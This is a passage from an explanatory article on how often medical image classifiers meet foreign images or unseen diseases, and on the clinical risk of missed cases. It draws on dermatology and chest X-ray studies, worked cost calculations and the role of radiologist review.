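Detector tests measure only the second factor. The other three depend on how a clinic works and which patients it sees, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### How common each group is

Few foreign images are likely to reach a diagnostic model in practice. The doctor's request names a body part, the radiographer positions the patient, and the image file usually records the type of machine and the part examined. Simple software can therefore reject a knee X-ray sent to a chest model without analysing the pixels, and anyone who opens the image will see that it shows a knee. However, detector benchmarks don't measure how many foreign images these checks stop, so this part of the argument is only plausible. The same checks can't stop an image of an unseen disease,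 because the body part, the machine and the file are all correct.

Researchers have counted cases of unseen diseases, at least in dermatology. Guha Roy and colleagues drew their cases from a teledermatology service, where dermatologists diagnose patients from photographs. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of others made up the remaining 20%. In the subset they used, the 199 rare conditions averaged about 16 cases each, or 0.1% of the total. A developer could reasonably ignore any one of these rare conditions, but together they affected about one patient in five.

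The 20% depends on how many conditions the developer lists. Guha Roy and colleagues required 100 cases per condition, and a lower minimum would have left fewer patients outside the list. The figure also can't be applied to a chest clinic. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show any abnormality, so the share that show only an unseen disease must be smaller.

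### What classifiers answer when they don't know the disease

The argument that missed cases carry the clinical risk usually assumes that the wrong answer will be reassuring. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analyses the competition that provides the largest test of this assumption, run in 2019 by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

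Entrants received 25,331 close-up images of eight skin conditions, including three cancers. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, which entrants knew they had to put in a ninth category. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 test images (25%) belonged in that category. The organisers chose the mixture, so the percentage doesn't show how common such conditions are.

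The 25 best entries recognised 11% of the unseen conditions on average, about what random guessing among nine categories would achieve. The table groups their answers by what a doctor might do next. Actinic keratosis has its own column because these sun-damaged patches can develop into cancer.

| Unseen condition | Called cancer | Called actinic keratosis | Given a benign label | Recognised as unseen |
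|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Normal variants, such as dark patches | 53% | 7% | 28% | 12% |
| Inflammation, such as eczema | 48% | 19% | 23% | 10% |
| Benign growths | 39% | 13% | 36% | 11% |
| Infections | 30% | 7% | 49% | 14% |
| All | 47% | 15% | 27% | 11% |

Most of these errors were false alarms. Combalia and colleagues suggest that the algorithms confused scars and inflamed skin with basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because all are pink. Since the unseen group was mostly benign, they expect the main harm to be unnecessary biopsies and anxious patients. A scar mislabeled as another benign condition would still be handled correctly. The infections are more worrying, because the algorithms gave half of them a benign label and they might have gone untreated.

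Whether a classifier raises a false alarm or gives false reassurance about an unseen disease therefore depends on the classes it was trained to recognize. Three of the eight skin classes were cancers, whereas chest X-ray models often default to "no finding", and in CheXseen, patients with only unseen diseases tended to be mistaken for healthy ones. A false alarm usually leads to another examination, which can correct it, but false reassurance may end the search for a diagnosis.

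The competition also compared the algorithms with 18 dermatologists, who gave 2,460 ratings of 1,269 test images. The dermatologists recognised 26% of the unseen conditions, while the algorithms averaged 6% and the top three recognised 1%. Those three detected cancer better than the average dermatologist, so their skill with known diseases did not extend to unseen ones. The dermatologists' 26% is also low, even for doctors who had only an image and no patient to question.

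Later evaluations can omit unseen diseases. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed them from the same test set because its method was built for the eight known classes. This allows a fair comparison of classifiers, but the resulting accuracy covers only 6,191 of the 8,238 images.

### How dangerous the unseen conditions are

Guha Roy and colleagues had dermatologists rate each of their 65 test conditions by the worst outcome it could cause if untreated. The researchers then compared their best group of networks with a simpler one that used a single "other" class.

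| Worst outcome without treatment | Cases | AUROC, simpler group | AUROC, best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent impairment, life-threatening injury or death | 64 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Harm that needs medical care to prevent permanent impairment | 296 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| No injury, or temporary discomfort | 577 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Some unseen diseases are clearly dangerous, but only 7% of unseen-disease cases were in the highest-risk category. If that share holds across the 20% of patients with rare conditions, about 1.4% of all patients have a high-risk condition that the classifier never learned. Even this figure may overstate the danger, because the category includes hives, which are only occasionally fatal.

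The high-risk cases were the easiest to detect. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the best group of networks would miss about 46% of the high-risk cases and more than 60% of the others. The AUROC of 0.89 for high-risk cases could easily be off by 0.05, because there were only 64 of them. Still, these results show no sign that detectors miss the most dangerous conditions most often.

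Guha Roy and colleagues also assigned penalties to mistakes. A wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1 point, whether the true condition is known or unseen. Unnecessarily sending a patient with a known condition to a doctor carries a penalty of 0.5, and correct decisions carry none. A dermatologist checked these values, which the paper describes as qualitative approximations.

The costs imply a rule for when to flag an image. Suppose the probability that it shows an unseen disease is u, and the classifier is right about 76% of known conditions. The average costs are:

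cost of answering = u + 0.24 × (1 − u)

cost of flagging = 0.5 × (1 − u)

The two are equal when u is about 0.21, so the detector should flag any image with more than a 21% chance of showing an unseen disease. But this limit gives a missed cancer the same penalty as a missed rash. If the penalty for a wrong answer about an unseen disease were 10 points instead of 1, the limit would fall to 2.5%, and the detector would have to flag far more patients.

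The best group of networks had a lower error penalty than the simpler one at every setting, and its penalty was lowest when it flagged 92% of the unseen conditions. Under the bell-curve model, that setting would also flag about half of the patients with common conditions. This trade-off would be worse in the clinic than in the test, because unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, about twice their real share.

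### Rare forms of known diseases

Some dangerous cases lie outside this calculation because the classifier has learned the disease but not the form the patient has. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied how good average performance can conceal such failures. "Hidden stratification" means that one label covers several visually or clinically distinct groups that nobody has labelled separately.

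One of their models detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. It found only 91.1% of the fractures labelled "cervical", which affect the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, based on these percentages, about seven of the 12 misses.

A second model had learned to recognise a collapsed lung. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, against an overall figure of 0.87. About 80% of the test cases had a drain. Those patients were already being treated, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed it. (The figures don't quite fit together, since a weighted average of the two groups would be about 0.91.)

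In the same study, a model for detecting abnormal bones and joints had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the lower score unlikely to affect patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. They also cite, but don't test, the "medical truism" that serious diseases are less common than mild ones.

An out-of-distribution detector isn't designed to catch rare subtypes, and many benchmarks would count flagging them as a false alarm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues instead sorted the model's features into clusters and looked for those with many errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method didn't usefully separate the bone and joint cases. The problem is still open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records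 available to developers often don't identify the groups in which a model fails.

### Ten thousand examinations

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 chest examinations through a classifier. Ten are foreign images, 200 show only an unseen disease, and the other 9,790 are in-distribution. Suppose also that the detector flags 99% of the foreign images, 11% of the unseen diseases and 5% of the rest. The 11% comes from the earlier bell-curve model of a small nodule, and its match with the ISIC result is a coincidence.

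| Images | Number | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Unseen disease only | 200 | 22 | 178 |
| In-distribution | 9,790 | 489.5 | 9,300.5 |

The detector accepts almost no foreign images, but it accepts 178 patients with an unseen disease. Accepting a foreign image would have to be about 1,780 times as harmful as accepting a patient with an unseen disease for the two groups to carry the same risk. Without the detector, that ratio would be 20, because 10 foreign images and 200 patients with an unseen disease would pass.

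The flags are also a poor guide to which patients need a second look. Of about 521 flagged images, only 22 (4%) show an unseen disease, roughly twice the 10 expected from picking 521 examinations at random. Acceptance is even less informative, since it lowers the chance that a patient has only an unseen disease from 2.0% to 1.9%.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 11%. A detector that caught half of the unseen diseases would miss 100, and about 17% of its flags would be for unseen diseases instead of 4%.

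### If a radiologist still reads the image

The main objection to calling these 178 cases a clinical risk is that a radiologist still reads the image in most hospitals, so the number of patients harmed depends on how often the radiologist finds what the software missed.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) compared the original radiology reports of 1,529 hospital patients in Denmark with a reference diagnosis. The reports identified 72.3% of abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of those with critical findings. The table applies these rates to the 178 accepted cases, which assumes that radiologists find unseen diseases as often as they found the abnormalities in the Danish study.

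| Share the radiologist catches | Patients with a missed unseen disease |
|---|---|
| 0%, no radiologist | 178 |
| 50% | 89 |
| 72.3% | 49 |
| 93.5% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

A careful radiologist removes most of the risk, and the detector reduces it only slightly further. If a radiologist catches 90% of unseen diseases without help, 20 of the 200 patients have a missed disease. With the detector, that number falls to about 18 if staff resolve every flag correctly, but the hospital would also have to review about 490 false alarms.

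But a "no finding" result might also make the radiologist less attentive. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 80% as a result, about 36 patients would have a missed disease, far more than with no software.

The evidence that a detector's miss makes radiologists more likely to miss the disease too is incomplete. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists raised more false alarms when the software gave a wrong result. This shows that a wrong result can influence a specialist, but the greater concern here is missed disease, which is the opposite error.

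Reading times are a more indirect clue. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews a study in which 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. The software saved an average of 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and only on those it marked as negative, where an unseen disease would tend to end up. A saving this small doesn't show that anyone missed anything, though. A 2026 reader study by Lemke and colleagues, summarised in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, likewise found faster reading without better accuracy.

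Software used to measure what radiologists miss can reveal only the kinds of finding it was built to detect. Topff and colleagues ran a commercial system over 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. They found that radiologists had missed clinically relevant nodules, collapsed lungs and areas of consolidation in 0.1% of the X-rays. If both the system and the radiologist missed an unseen disease, the study wouldn't count it.

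### If nobody reads it

The first row of the table describes autonomous reporting, in which software issues a "normal" report without human review. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK law currently rules this out because a human must sign off each report. In Europe, the company Oxipit has obtained the first certificate for an autonomous reporting product.

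Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, including a large trial of their own. The software detected a pooled 97.8% of abnormal X-rays, and they conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. However, only two studies were prospective. The table, calculated from counts in the review, shows why a low error rate among "normal" reports can be misleading.

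| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal X-rays called normal | Share of all abnormal X-rays | Share of "normal" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 1,011 | 33% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 749 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Singapore, hospital | 20,944 | 299 | 2% | 5% |
| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 10 | 1% | 8% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only 0.1% of its "normal" reports were wrong because almost everyone was healthy. The Danish system missed only 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but 8% of its "normal" reports were wrong because most of the patients were ill.

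These totals don't separate unseen diseases from known diseases that the software overlooked. So a low overall miss rate could hide a high one for unseen diseases, just as the average for hip fractures hid the figure for cervical ones. A silent trial, in which software processes real patients' images without affecting their care, could measure the two kinds of miss separately. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective silent trial in several centres and analyses the software's failures.

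The severity of the misses matters as well as their number. In a later Danish study led by Plesner, the software made critical misses in 2.2% of cases and radiologists in 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Plesner suggested that radiologists avoid some severe errors because they consider the patient's clinical situation. He still estimated in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release that software could report more than half of normal chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, but he wanted a prospective test before widespread use.

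Autonomous reporting would also make unseen diseases harder to discover. Hospitals now find reporting errors partly through audits that compare one radiologist's reading with another's, and Nash and colleagues note that these audits disappear when no radiologist reads the image. They propose that radiologists re-read a random selection of "normal" X-rays. In the example above, a 5% sample of the accepted images would contain about 474 examinations, nine of them with an unseen disease. A sample that size might reveal a general problem, but it could easily miss a disease that affects one patient in 1,000.

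### Harmless near inputs and floods of foreign ones

A high miss rate on a mixed "near" group can't be converted directly into a number of harmed patients, because not every near input is a risk. A classifier may read a scan from a new machine correctly, and a patient with an unseen disease may already be receiving the right care for other reasons.

A classifier can also be unreliable on diseases it was trained to recognize. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle changes in how an X-ray is taken can make a classifier less accurate without triggering a distance-based detector. Some of the risk from missed inputs that resemble the training data may therefore come from familiar diseases in images taken slightly differently.

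Foreign images can also arrive in bulk. If a routing fault sent 2,000 knee X-rays to the chest model, a detector that catches 99% would accept 20 of them, and the sudden rise in flags would alert staff. A poorly matched detector could accept nearly all 2,000. On the surgical task, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.28 for bowel polyps, which on the bell-curve model means catching fewer than 1% of them when 5% of ordinary images are flagged. The risk from foreign images is small only while the detector or the earlier checks keep working.

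An unseen disease can also affect many patients at once. A chest CT model trained before 2020 had no examples of COVID-19. The brightness detector that Vasiliuk and colleagues tested missed 54% of COVID-19 scans. At that rate, it would have accepted about 540 of the first 1,000.
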